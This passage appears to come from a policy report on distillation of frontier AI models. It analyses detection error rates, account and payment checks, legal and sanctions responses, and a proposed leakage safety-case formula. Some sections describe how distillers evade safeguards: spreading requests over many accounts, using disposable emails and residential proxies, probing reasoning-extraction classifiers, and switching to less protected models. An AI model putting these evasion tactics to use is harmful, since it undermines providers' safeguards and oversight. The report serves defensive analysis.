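These signs are weaker when a distiller spreads its requests across many accounts. By Anthropic's figures, the requests that Moonshot forwarded averaged fewer than six per account per day, and Xiaomi's averaged about 13. Alibaba's averaged around 850 at the peak of its campaign, but a small team running coding agents all day could reach that too. High volume can also come from fraud that doesn't involve training a model. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play thousands of fake people on dating apps, and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

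Providers therefore look for groups of accounts that share payment details, network addresses or timing. Anthropic describes one account created with a random email address and operated through American servers. The operator's logins led to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used, and the account turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to an organization so that it can act against all of them at once. Alibaba made this harder in its first pool of accounts by using disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections.

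A distiller can also learn from being blocked. One lab sent Anthropic more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it tried to avoid giving such feedback by making some safeguards invisible to customers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to get right because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and wrongly flag very few requests. Within days it called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologized, and began telling customers whenever a safeguard had moved their request to an older model.

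### Why a small error rate matters

Suppose a provider receives a billion requests a day, of which 3 million come from a distiller. Its detector catches 90% of the distiller's requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else's. It then blocks 2.7 million of the distiller's requests and 997,000 honest ones, so the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{2{,}700{,}000}{2{,}700{,}000+997{,}000}\approx 0.73.$$

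About a quarter of blocked requests come from honest customers, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of honest requests. That share depends heavily on how much of the traffic comes from distillers. The next table keeps the total at a billion requests and the detection rate at 90%, and varies the size of the campaign and the false-positive rate.

| Distiller's requests per day | Comparable campaign | Correct blocks, 0.1% false positives | Correct blocks, 0.01% false positives |
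|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | Alibaba at its peak | 73% | 96% |
| 860,000 | DeepSeek's average in July | 44% | 89% |
| 20,000 | Xiaomi's average | 2% | 15% |

If the provider acted on single requests, a detector that works acceptably against Alibaba's campaign would be nearly useless against one the size of Xiaomi's.

Anthropic's stated false-positive rate, which 许 gives as under 0.1%, is for a two-stage classifier. In such classifiers, a first check that takes little compute usually screens every request, and a more careful check examines those the first one flags. If the first check wrongly flagged 2% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirmed 4% of those, the combined rate would be 0.08%.

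The published rate is not enough for the calculation, because Anthropic has not said what share of attempts the classifier catches or how common attempts are. It is also unclear whether 0.1% is a share of honest requests, as in the example, or a share of blocks. If it is a share of blocks, fewer than one block in a thousand is a mistake, which is far better than one in four. Either way, the classifier looks for attempts to extract reasoning, so it would not detect a distiller who sends ordinary programming questions and keeps the answers.

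### Bans and charges

A provider can reduce mistaken bans by waiting for more evidence. In the example, the odds that a random request comes from the distiller are about 3 to 997. The provider flags 90% of the distiller's requests and 0.1% of honest ones, so one flag multiplies the odds by 900, to about 2.7 to 1. If a second request from the same account is flagged independently, the odds rise to about 2,400 to 1, and a ban is then very unlikely to be a mistake.

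But errors on one account are seldom independent. Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* lists common causes of refusals in the reasoning category, including a scratchpad that the model fills in before answering and a field named "reasoning" in structured output. A developer who innocently built such a field into a product could have every request refused and look like a persistent attacker. Anthropic advises changing the prompt, and contacting support if a reworded request still fails.

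Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that accounts that repeatedly attempt extraction face tighter usage limits and may then be banned. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began. An account that sends 850 requests a day gets about 70 answers in two hours, so if each account were banned after that time, a distiller would need about 14,000 accounts to collect a million answers. The distiller could send requests faster, but that would create the sudden heavy use the three agencies tell providers to watch for. Fast bans make a campaign more expensive but do not rule it out, since one reseller had more than 20,000 accounts. Anthropic concedes that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past all its new defenses, and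 that it does not know how long the improvement will last.

Charging for blocked requests raises the distiller's costs further. At $5 per million input tokens, a blocked request with 10,000 tokens costs five cents. In the billion-request example, the distiller would pay $135,000 a day for blocked requests, and honest customers together would pay about $50,000. Anthropic limits the harm to honest customers by charging only in categories where it measures few false positives: biology, reasoning extraction, and help with building competing AI models. Requests that its cyber classifier refuses before any output remain free. Anthropic still earns a little from false positives in the three charged categories, and outsiders have to trust its measurement of how many there are.

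### Real customers with real tasks

Detection works worst when someone other than the distiller writes the requests. SenseTime bought transcripts of people using Claude for their own work, and nothing in their prompts showed that a company would later train on them. A provider might identify the reseller that saved the transcripts, but it could not tell which conversations the reseller would sell.

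Requests rerouted from customers are nearly as hard to detect. When DeepSeek forwarded a customer's Claude Code request to Anthropic, it looked like ordinary use because a programmer had written it in Claude Code.

If the distiller's requests are just like everyone else's, a content classifier flags both at the same rate. Suppose the distiller sends 3 million of 1 billion requests and the classifier flags 0.1% of them. It would flag 3,000 of the distiller's requests and 997,000 honest ones, so only 0.3% of its flags would be correct, no better than choosing requests at random. Making the classifier stricter would block more honest requests along with more of the distiller's.

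Anthropic caught Moonshot and DeepSeek, but it had evidence beyond the customers' questions. Both companies used fraudulent accounts, and both later sent Claude's encrypted reasoning back in new sessions to have it written out. A company that bought transcripts and used only the answers and summaries in them would not need to do either. Anthropic's count of campaigns is therefore likely to miss the kind of distillation that is hardest to detect, in which the distiller never contacts the provider.

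### Checking who the customer is

A provider that cannot recognize a distiller's requests can still check who is paying for them. Anthropic can require identity verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for education, security research and startup accounts, according to TechInformed. These checks are meant to catch invented identities, but some distillers use real ones. A stolen API key belongs to a customer who has already passed verification. MiniMax's shell company could show genuine registration papers, so only a check of its ownership would have revealed its connection to MiniMax.

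Regional bans have a similar weakness, since most of the accounts that Anthropic traced to Moonshot appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The bans can also help distillers who buy transcripts. Without Anthropic's ban on China, many ordinary Chinese users would have no reason to go through a reseller, and resellers would have fewer transcripts to sell. But Chinese labs could then open accounts under their own names. Anthropic says it also maintains the ban for national security reasons.

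Usage caps limit how much any one account can collect. If every account were limited to 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to reach its peak daily volume, instead of about 3,500. But many programmers would also reach a cap that low partway through the workday, because a coding agent can send dozens of requests for a single task. Setting lower caps for new accounts disrupts honest customers less, since most of them start small, but it gives distillers another reason to steal established accounts.

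In hazardous fields, a provider can vet users before answering them. Anthropic came to favor this for biology after reviewing how researchers with links to foreign states used Claude. One researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins with the stated aim of finding painkillers, but the same work could help someone design a paralytic. Anthropic's classifier let most of it through because it is designed to keep novices away from known biological weapons. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users.

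Vetting keeps the most dangerous answers from unknown customers, including distillers, so a student model cannot learn them directly. It does not cover the ordinary answers that can teach a student general skills. It also depends on knowing what a trusted institution will do with the answers. Some of the research Anthropic found worrying was part of state-supported programs, where the institution could be who it claimed to be.

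### Selling only to selected customers

The strictest option short of withdrawing a model is to choose its customers one by one, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. Every distillation attack that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese lab between February and its September report targeted a generally available model. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview.

The absence of attempts to distill Mythos is some evidence that restricted release works. A provider with 200 customers can know each of them, and a false alarm leads to a telephone call instead of a million blocked requests. Resellers cannot open thousands of accounts for a product that has no public sign-up, and distillation traffic would stand out more among a few hundred known organizations than among the general public. If a lab had tried to collect millions of exchanges from Mythos, Anthropic would probably have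 noticed.

But the labs also had little need to reach Mythos. Anthropic sells Fable, which belongs to the same class of models, to anyone in a supported country, and Opus was good enough for most of what the distillers wanted. Nobody knows how hard they would have worked to reach Mythos if it had been the only strong teacher available. The finding also doesn't cover small-scale leakage, such as a customer's employee selling a few thousand transcripts, which might be enough for a cold start.

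Unauthorized users may also get around access restrictions. In April, Anthropic was investigating claims that this had happened with Mythos, according to Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems*. Such users aren't necessarily distilling the model, but anyone who can use it can save its answers.

Restriction also has a serious drawback, since everyone outside the chosen group loses the use of the model. A company can accept this for one specialized product. If it restricted its main models in the same way, it would give up most of its business, and many of its customers would move to a competitor with open sign-up, as would the distillers.

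### The least protected provider

Zhipu's attempt to copy cyber skills shows how easily distillers can switch from one model to another. Anthropic reports that before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public data on software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. They first tried to have Fable solve the challenges. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, they collected solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. Anthropic says the researchers chose these two models expressly because they judged the safeguards weaker.

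One of the two models was Anthropic's own. A developer that keeps selling older models with lighter safeguards can undermine the safeguards on its newest one, since a weaker model may still be a capable grader. The other model's developer may not have known that a distiller had turned to its model because of Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic reported a fall of 90 to 99% in extracted reasoning, but it measured this only on its own platform, so the figure does not show how much distillers' total extraction fell. Suppose a distiller gets half its reasoning traces from each of two providers, and one of them cuts extraction by 99%. If the distiller cannot replace the lost traces, its total falls by about half. If it can replace them all from the other provider, its total does not fall at all, even though the first provider still measures a 99% fall.

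Switching models usually leaves the distiller worse off. The second model may be worse at the task or more expensive, and the distiller has to adapt its software. Zhipu had wanted Fable but settled for another model. Still, GLM 5.3's exploits for Firefox show that Fable's safeguards did not keep Zhipu from building a model with serious cyber skills. It is unknown how much of that ability came from the distilled solutions.

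The science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, as methods of detecting distillation improve (Axios). For this to happen, most providers would have to improve their detection, including the cloud companies and model routers that resell access. Even then, a distiller could fall back on an open-weight model, which can be run without an account that the developer could ban.

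### Sharing among competitors

Because distillers spread their traffic over several companies, each company may see too little to recognize a campaign. One provider may not recognize a payment card or prompt template that another recently banned. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing such information through the Frontier Model Forum, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

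Companies also exchange information directly. In the dating-app case, Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. The US government is a third channel. In an April memo, the White House promised to tell American companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate, according to Security Management. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called for broader information sharing to compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and model routers. Routers see traffic to many models, but they are the hardest to include because they may lose money by blocking it.

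Competition law limits what the companies can do together. In the US and the EU, rivals may not agree on prices or divide up customers, and a joint refusal to serve someone can be an illegal boycott. Sharing technical warning signs carries much less legal risk. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and reveals nothing about prices or business plans.

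Distillation fits that reasoning less well than an ordinary cyberattack does, because the suspected attacker competes with every company in the group. A cautious arrangement would let companies share network addresses, signs of payment fraud and descriptions of extraction techniques, while each decides alone whom to ban. An agreement to hide their models' reasoning from customers would be much riskier, because the leading sellers would be agreeing to make their products less useful. Privacy also limits what companies can share, because a suspicious request may contain the personal data of a customer whose conversation a distiller forwarded.

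### Distillers are paying customers

A provider that blocks distillers loses the revenue they bring in. 许 reports that Anthropic says it has given up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic. At the mixed price of $9 per million tokens used earlier for Alibaba's campaign, each trillion tokens would bring in about $9 million. The loss is probably smaller, because resellers often pay less than list price and a provider may have to refund charges on a stolen card.

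Anthropic admits that AI companies often have an incentive not to restrict distillers, because defenses are expensive and doing nothing is easier. A company that acts alone also bears the whole cost, while the distiller can take its business to a competitor. If three providers with similar models each earn $10 million a year from distillers and one turns that business away, the other two may earn $15 million each while distillers copy as much capability as before.

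The developer of a leading model still has one strong commercial reason to act, since a distiller is using its answers to build a competing product. That motive favors protecting the skills customers pay for, such as programming, whether or not they are the most dangerous. It is weaker for a company whose model is slightly behind the best, and it hardly applies to a router or cloud company that sells everyone's models and earns a fee on each request.

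## Contracts, law and state action against distillation

A provider that fails to stop a distiller can still try to hold it liable, starting with the contract that every customer accepts. Anthropic's commercial terms, as recorded by the tracking site ConductAtlas in May 2026, forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without the company's approval. OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses forbids using its output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", with some exceptions. OpenAI's Education terms contain a similar clause and also ban automatic extraction of output.

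These clauses protect the companies' business and limit leakage only as a side effect. A laboratory that trains a small chemistry model on Claude's answers for its own use might not compete with Anthropic, but the model could still be dangerous if someone published it.

A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Whoever opened Moonshot's fraudulent accounts accepted Anthropic's terms, even under a false name, but SenseTime bought transcripts from others and may never have agreed to anything. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competitor, so a reseller who sold transcripts for that purpose broke its contract. American law lets a company sue an outsider who deliberately induces a breach, but Anthropic would have to prove that SenseTime knew about the terms and caused the reseller to break them. People who later download the student model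 have no contract with Anthropic.

Enforcement abroad is even harder, because Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments and a distiller that used invented names and virtual payment cards may have no assets in the US for a court to seize. Damages are also difficult to calculate. If the distiller paid for its answers, Anthropic's main loss is the business it lost to the student model, and to estimate this Anthropic would need to know how much the student learned from Claude. In practice, the terms are therefore most useful for justifying a ban. Lichtenberg noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February.

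### Who owns an answer

A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies a protected work, even a company that bought its copy from someone else and has no contract with the owner. But a model's answer may have no copyright owner.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had listed his AI system as the only author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. The appeals court did not rule out protection for people who use AI as a tool, so a developer could argue that its engineers shaped the answers through their training choices. But those choices affect the wording of any particular answer only indirectly. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that even a user's prompts generally give too little control over the result to make the user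 its author. Reasoning traces are especially poor candidates for copyright, since neither the engineers nor the user wrote them.

In 2023, a Beijing court recognized copyright in an AI-generated picture and gave it to the user who had written the prompts. By that reasoning, a distiller might own the answers it collected.

Providers also transfer any rights they have in outputs to their customers. ConductAtlas records that Anthropic's terms transfer its interest "(if any)" to the customer, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* shows a similar transfer by OpenAI. Anthropic makes the transfer conditional on the customer's compliance, so it could argue that a distiller never received the rights, but this would help only if Anthropic had rights in the outputs to begin with.

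A provider with a valid copyright could still face a fair use defense, which allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books the company had lawfully bought was fair use, though keeping a library of pirated books was not. A distiller could cite that ruling against Anthropic, which could reply with *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025). In that case, another judge rejected fair use for Ross, which had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival research tool. Ross appealed. The second case is closer to distillation because the two companies competed directly, but people rather than a model had written the summaries.

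### Secrets and unauthorized access

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The answers a company sells to millions of customers do not qualify, but model weights and hidden reasoning might. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. If a distiller used false accounts to gain access, the provider would argue that this was misrepresentation, and the distiller would argue that it had only studied a product it paid for.

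*Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) offers the provider some support. A competitor had used a bot to collect insurance quotes in bulk from a public website. The appeals court held that taking enough quotes to reconstruct much of the database could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Anthropic could make the same argument about Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, but it would have to define the secret that Alibaba took, which is harder for general programming skill than for a database. Anthropic would have a better case for reasoning traces, because its encryption and extraction classifiers help show that it tried to keep them secret.

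In the best-known recent verdict on AI trade secrets, a jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software. The verdict doesn't settle whether a customer can steal a trade secret by querying a model.

Whether computer-misuse law applies to distillation depends on how the distiller gained access. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization, or using authorized access to obtain information that is off limits to the user. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for money had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper purpose did not change that. A customer with a valid account who later trains a model on the answers can make a similar defense.

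A distiller with a stolen API key has no such defense, and one that opens new accounts after a ban has a weak one. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that Power Ventures acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. Alibaba's move to a second pool of accounts looks similar. But a strong case does not ensure that a defendant in China will appear before an American court. According to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), the White House considers both acts inadequate against large-scale extraction.

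### Washington's response

The White House set out its position in NSTM-4, a memo by Michael Kratsios dated April 23, 2026. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the memo as one of two steps that month towards a government response. The other was a House committee's vote for a bill to identify and punish distillers. Neither the July accusation against Moonshot nor the agencies' September advisory imposed a penalty.

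The most important proposed penalty is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which American companies may not export many products without a license. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had listed nobody for distillation by mid-October. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still calling for such listings in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The government could act without a new law, and IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends considering both the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which authorizes sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets.

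Two bills would create a procedure specifically for distillation: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act. Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim introduced the BLADE Act with two colleagues. Both bills would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organizations that have carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied fraudulent accounts. The government would then publish a list of attackers and decide on penalties.

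| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 15, 2026 | August 5, 2026 |
| Entity List | A government committee votes on whether to add an attacker | Commerce must add every attacker it identifies |
| Freezing property in the US | The president may do so | The president must do so |
| Waiver | None | The president may waive penalties in the national interest |
| Progress | Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 on April 22 | Awaiting action in the Banking Committee |

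The Senate bill makes penalties mandatory unless the president intervenes, but the sponsors' announcement describes it as authorizing them (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the House bill would cost about $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

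Neither bill had become law by mid-November. Each will lapse unless Congress passes it before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

In October, House members Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed a more modest measure, the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), the bill would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack so as to exclude the normal sharing of open models. The guidance would not punish anyone, but courts and regulators could use it as a standard for judging a provider's precautions.

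The only new rule already in force concerns chips. Since November 19, the Commerce Department has required licenses intended to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of American computing power in overseas data centers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule does not prohibit distillation, but it limits the reinforcement learning and other training that a distiller needs to do afterwards. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out that distillation could undercut the chip restrictions, since it lets Chinese developers draw on work that American companies have already done.

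### China's warning

China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported that Beijing objected in July to possible US sanctions. By September, Beijing was warning of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 already allows the government to freeze the assets of people and organizations that help impose measures it considers discriminatory, and to ban business with them.

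Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it has little to lose there. American companies that manufacture or sell in China have much more to lose, although they have nothing to do with distillation. Their losses could make a president more willing to use the waiver in the Senate bill, and Chinese developers may consider this when they judge how likely punishment is.

### Objections to the bills

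Most of the dispute is about who else the bills would cover. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. But developers use distillation every day, so SCSP treats authorization as the key distinction. Both bills try to make this distinction by exempting training that complies with a provider's terms, which lets the provider decide what is allowed.

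Under either bill, unauthorized extraction counts as an attack if it gets around access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that forbid training on outputs. 何 reports criticism that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and can change often. The proposed alternative would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. It would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, but not a researcher who used a real name and broke a clause in the terms.

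The Senate bill would reach beyond China. It applies to anyone located in a "country of concern" and to any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack. Suppose a Canadian university repeated the s1 experiment with a model whose terms forbid it. If Commerce identified this as an attack, it would have to put the university on the Entity List unless the president granted a waiver. An American university that did the same would face no penalty under the bill. Prosecutors and sponsors may have no interest in such a case, but a university's lawyers might still advise against the research. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

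The evidence is another problem. Both bills let officials infer an attacker's purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, coordination between accounts, and the timing of another model's development. These are reasonable clues, and Anthropic relies on similar ones. But the agencies mismatched teacher and student models in their September advisory, and the Senate bill would attach mandatory penalties to the same sort of assessment without setting a standard of proof. Requiring a public summary of the evidence for each accusation, as critics of the House bill reportedly propose, would let outsiders catch such mistakes.

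American developers also trained on other people's work, often without permission. CyberScoop notes that they face lawsuits from news organizations and artists. Reddit has sued Anthropic, alleging that it breached the site's user agreement by collecting users' posts. Anthropic is therefore resisting a contract claim much like the one it could bring against a distiller, and a ruling for either side could help the other in a later case. The campaigns against Claude differ in the scale of their account fraud, so a law aimed at fraud is easier to defend against this comparison than one based on terms of service.

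Bahrad Sokhansanj argues in Lawfare that lawmakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models. If Chinese developers would reach the same capabilities a month later without distillation, broad sanctions would delay them very little. Congress could reasonably act on account fraud before it has that answer, since fraud is wrong whatever the student model learns. It has a weaker case for restricting open-weight research, because the benefit depends entirely on how much distillation contributes.

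### Deterrence and delay

Punishment deters a company only if the expected cost exceeds the expected gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that distillation is worth $100 million to a developer and sanctions would cost it $2 billion. The chance of punishment then has to be above 5% to deter it. A developer already hurt by restrictions might lose only another $200 million from new sanctions, so the chance would have to be above 50%.

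This difference matters because the US government put SenseTime on the Entity List in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, for other reasons, and Anthropic's report attributes later distillation to both. The listings did not stop them, although a company that still has access to American technology, such as Alibaba, would have more to lose from being listed. Sanctions on account resellers may work better, since a reseller earns little from each customer and needs payment services that are often subject to American law.

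The Business Times reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the new computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. It also reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies. They concern the effects of technical defenses and chip controls, and don't show that a law against distillation would also delay releases.

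Capabilities can keep spreading even when a flagship model is delayed. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which the company says matches models three to four times its size. A developer relying on legal delay in a safety case would have to consider the particular dangerous skill and every company that might release a model with it, rather than one postponed release.

Legal action is least effective against a student model whose weights are already public. Sanctions could deter American cloud companies from hosting it, and a court could order its developer to take down the official copy, but people would still have the copies they had already downloaded.

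## What a leakage claim in a safety case would contain

A developer has to estimate leakage before it starts selling a model's outputs, and the safety case for the launch is the obvious place to do it. None of the companies' frameworks contains wording for such a claim, so the version below is a new proposal. It follows the 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues, in which a hypothetical developer sets a risk threshold, forecasts risk a month ahead, keeps testing after launch and acts before risk crosses the threshold.

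For a model that goes on sale at the start of January, the top claim might read:

> Outputs that this deployment releases from January to March will not bring any model without safeguards above the danger threshold T before the end of April.

Here T is a score on a named test of a dangerous capability, such as the score at which experts judge that a model could guide a novice through making a particular weapon. In Clymer and colleagues' example, T is instead an amount of expected harm. A model "without safeguards" is one that people can run without functioning refusals, classifiers or monitoring, which describes nearly every open-weight model.

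The claim needs two dates because saved exchanges remain usable. A distiller who collects answers in March can use them to train a better base model that comes out in April, even if the teacher model is withdrawn at the end of March.

Four sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | What it asserts | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Distillers will obtain at most N useful exchanges | Detected campaigns; tests of the developer's own defenses | A campaign, or a stock of transcripts, larger than N |
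| Transfer | A student that trains on N exchanges stays below T | Students that the developer trains itself | A test student, or a real one, above T |
| Safeguards | The student will have no working safeguards, unless strong evidence shows otherwise | Tests of earlier students; their developers' release habits | For the exception only: published weights or an easy jailbreak |
| Baseline | Without these outputs, open-weight models will stay below a stated score until the end of April | Scores of successive open-weight models; control students | An open-weight model stronger than the forecast |

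### The threshold formula

Let $W$ be the base model's score on the dangerous-capability test before distillation, $S$ the teacher's score and $g$ the share of the gap recovered. The student then reaches

$$W+g(S-W),$$

and the claim holds while this is below $T$, which means while

$$S<W+\frac{T-W}{g}.$$

The scores in this table are invented:

| W | S | T | g | Student's score | Claim holds while S is below | Result |
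|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 60 | 0.4 | 50 | 105 | holds |
| 30 | 80 | 60 | 0.7 | 65 | 72.9 | fails |
| 50 | 80 | 60 | 0.4 | 62 | 75 | fails |

With a weak base model and a $g$ of 0.4, the student stops ten points short of the threshold. The claim fails if a better training method raises $g$ to 0.7. It also fails if $g$ stays at 0.4 and someone publishes a base model that scores 50, even though the developer has changed nothing about its own model or safeguards.

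The limit of 105 does not mean that any teacher scoring up to 100 is safe to sell, because $g$ may rise with $S$, as it did in the experiments by Kaunismaa and colleagues.

A developer can also solve the formula for the base model's score at which the claim fails:

$$W^*=\frac{T-gS}{1-g}=\frac{60-0.4\times 80}{0.6}\approx 46.7.$$

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 at the start of January and the top score rises by 4 points a month. The top score passes 46.7 after about 4.2 months, in early May. At the end of April, the best base model scores 46 and the student scores 59.6, just under the threshold. The example claim therefore ends with April, although a careful developer would leave a larger margin.

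Without the outputs, open-weight models would reach 60 after 7.5 months, in mid-August. In this example, selling the outputs brings the danger forward by about 3.3 months, which is the figure needed to assess marginal risk.

### Where a single score misleads

The formula assumes that a small increase in score always means a small increase in danger. But in chemistry, one wrong solvent can make a procedure useless, and correcting it can make the procedure work. To test whether scoring methods detect such mistakes, Kaunismaa and colleagues had a model insert realistic errors into good answers. One method, which counts the technical keywords in an answer, lowered the score for only 10.5% of the errors. Their own method, in which a strong model compares each part of the answer with reference answers, caught 50.9%.

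They also scored correct, published procedures for harmless chemicals. These contained about 40% of the expected keywords, roughly the same as answers from an open-weight Llama model, while answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 82%. Using keyword scores in the formula would therefore imply that Llama was about as good as the published procedures and Claude far better. On the comparison method's scale of 0 to 8, the published procedures scored 4.6, Claude 2.6 and Llama 0.8.

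A poorly designed score can understate danger as well as overstate it. A student that picks up the teacher's vocabulary without its accuracy gets a high $g$ and may be harmless. Another student might become dangerous by learning to avoid the one mistake that had ruined its procedures, while its keyword count barely rises.

Averaging scores across tasks causes a similar problem. A student with an average score of 50 might get halfway through every task, or complete half of them and fail the rest. An attacker may need to complete only one task, so $T$ should count the tasks for which experts consider the finished output usable, with a separate limit for each kind of harm.

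The number of attempts matters too. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, reinforcement learning did more than distillation to raise the share of mathematics problems that models solved on the first attempt, but distillation did more to raise the share they solved at least once in many attempts. If a student develops a working exploit in 5% of independent attempts, it has a 92% chance of developing at least one in 50 attempts. An attacker can test exploits quickly and discard the failures, but testing a chemical procedure is slow and dangerous, so success on the first attempt is a better measure for chemical procedures.

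### How much data distillers can collect

A developer can start by totaling the campaigns it has caught, but that gives only a minimum. OpenAI disclosed one campaign on September 30 and said the earliest activity it had seen was in the first week of July, so the operators may have been collecting reasoning for weeks before the company noticed.

To estimate what it misses, the developer could give a red team a budget to collect as many useful exchanges as possible before the fraud staff notice. The fraud staff would not be told about the exercise.

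Comparing two detection methods gives another estimate. Suppose payment records identify 100 groups of distilling accounts, a classifier identifies 80, and 40 groups are on both lists. The payment records identified half of the groups that the classifier found. If the two methods work independently, the payment records probably identified about half of all groups, so the total would be about 200, of which the developer has found 140 and missed 60. The true total is likely to be higher, because a distiller careful enough to evade one method will often evade the other.

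Neither approach detects transcripts that a reseller has saved from ordinary customers. The developer has to add an allowance for these, perhaps estimated from the traffic of resellers it has identified. Since a reseller can sell the same transcripts to several companies, $N$ should cover everything that one distiller could buy or collect, even if no single account produced much of it.

### What safeguards to assume

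The developer should normally assume that the student has no safeguards. Anthropic says that its own safeguards do not transfer, and experiments on refusals mostly support this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* cites a parallel study in which several kinds of distillation weakened students' safety. Training on the teacher's logits did about 50% more damage than training on its answers alone.

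A more optimistic assumption could be reasonable if the only company able to train a dangerous student keeps the student's weights secret and serves it behind good classifiers. But the developer would then be relying on a competitor's future decisions, and that competitor could publish the weights a month later.

A developer loses little by assuming that a distilled model will have no safeguards when most of the likely distillers publish their weights. The assumption also avoids a question the developer has no good way to answer before launch.

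### When others would cross the threshold anyway

The developer can run its dangerous-capability test on each new open-weight model and extrapolate the trend in scores. Any gains these models got from training on other companies' outputs belong in $W$, because a distiller can add this teacher's answers to what the base model has already learned.

The trend also includes the effect of leakage from the developer's own earlier models. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, calls distillation a strategic vulnerability that, if unaddressed, helps China's developers remain "an even faster follower". The developer should include this effect when forecasting the base model that a distiller will have in April, since the distillation has already happened, but remove it to estimate when open-weight models would cross $T$ without its outputs, as with any baseline for marginal risk.

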